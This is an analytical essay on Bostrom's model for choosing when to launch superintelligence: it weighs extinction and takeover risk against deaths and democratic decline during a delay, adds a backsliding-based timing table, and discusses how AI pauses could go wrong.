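Bostrom does consider deliberate delay, but asks a narrower question about which launch date would be best for people alive today. The paper compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it at once would then lengthen the average life if

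(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When waiting is possible, safety research reduces the risk over time, but in the model about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. The best launch date is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify that year's deaths. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent and falls at the same rate, the wait is about eight months. In both cases, the risk at launch is roughly 19 percent.

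Bostrom adds that caring less about distant years favours waiting, because it shrinks the benefit of living for centuries, while a large improvement in the quality of life usually favours an earlier launch. He also argues that the old, the ill and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

The most useful addition is the distinction between the time before anyone can build AGI and a pause after that point. Researchers would probably make their fastest progress in the first weeks and months of such a pause, because they could study the actual system and use it to help them. Progress would get harder after a year or so. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

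The model provides very little information about bad government. In it, a much longer life outweighs almost any loss of freedom, as long as life remains worth living. Suppose superintelligence worked as intended but a dictator controlled it, and everyone lived for 1,400 years at half their present quality of life. That would count as 700 years at their present quality, so building superintelligence immediately would still be better than never building it at any extinction risk below 94 percent.

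Some readers objected that AI could make life worse than death, for example if a few people gained complete power over everyone else. Others replied that rulers with capable machines would have no economic reason to enslave anyone. But past rulers have also wanted to dominate and humiliate people, and machines would not remove that motive. Bostrom's model doesn't include outcomes worse than death, which would be the most important ones for anyone worried about lock-in under a tyrant.

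Haggstrom adds that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a second analysis, aimed at reducing existential risk, was left for later and "might never get done".

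### Putting political decline into a timing model

A similar calculation, which Bostrom does not make, can include future generations by treating political decline, instead of ordinary deaths, as the harm from waiting. Suppose the value of the future falls at the same yearly rate as V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has fallen since its peak, which is about 0.8 percent with countries counted equally and 2.3 percent with countries weighted by GDP. The table shows how high takeover risk must be for another year of waiting to be worthwhile.

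| Yearly fall in the value of the future | If takeover risk falls by a tenth each year | If it falls by a fiftieth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | above 7% | above 28% |
| 2.3% | above 18% | above 53% |

For example, if takeover risk is 18 percent and another year lowers it to about 16 percent, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by about 2 percent, from 82 to 84 percent. The faster political decline would cancel that gain.

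The calculation favors the argument from backsliding by assuming that every loss in the index does proportional and permanent damage to the future, but most countries in the average will not control advanced AI, and some will recover. Even with this assumption, waiting is worthwhile at fairly modest levels of takeover risk if safety research is productive. If it is not, waiting is hard to justify unless takeover risk is very high. The most important number in the table is how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and it is also one of the least certain because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured it.

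### How a pause could go wrong

All these models assume that a single decision-maker can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that real pauses could turn out worse than no pause. A pause could lead to military secrecy and authoritarian enforcement. It might also cause a recession, and people who expect to grow poorer may fight harder over what there is. That could speed up the democratic decline that makes waiting harmful.

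Governments might also pause AI development too early, before anyone can study the most dangerous systems. They might then learn little, and the public might refuse to support a second pause when it would be more useful. Badly written rules could similarly make companies fill in forms instead of reducing the danger.

Bostrom also fears that a short pause could become permanent. When the pause was due to end, launching would still look frightening, and officials who were neither old nor ill would have reason to wait another year. A fixed end date or a required legislative vote on each extension would make repeated extensions harder. Neither would help much in a country where the executive already ignored the legislature. A government's institutions therefore affect how safely it can delay AI as well as how safely it can use it.
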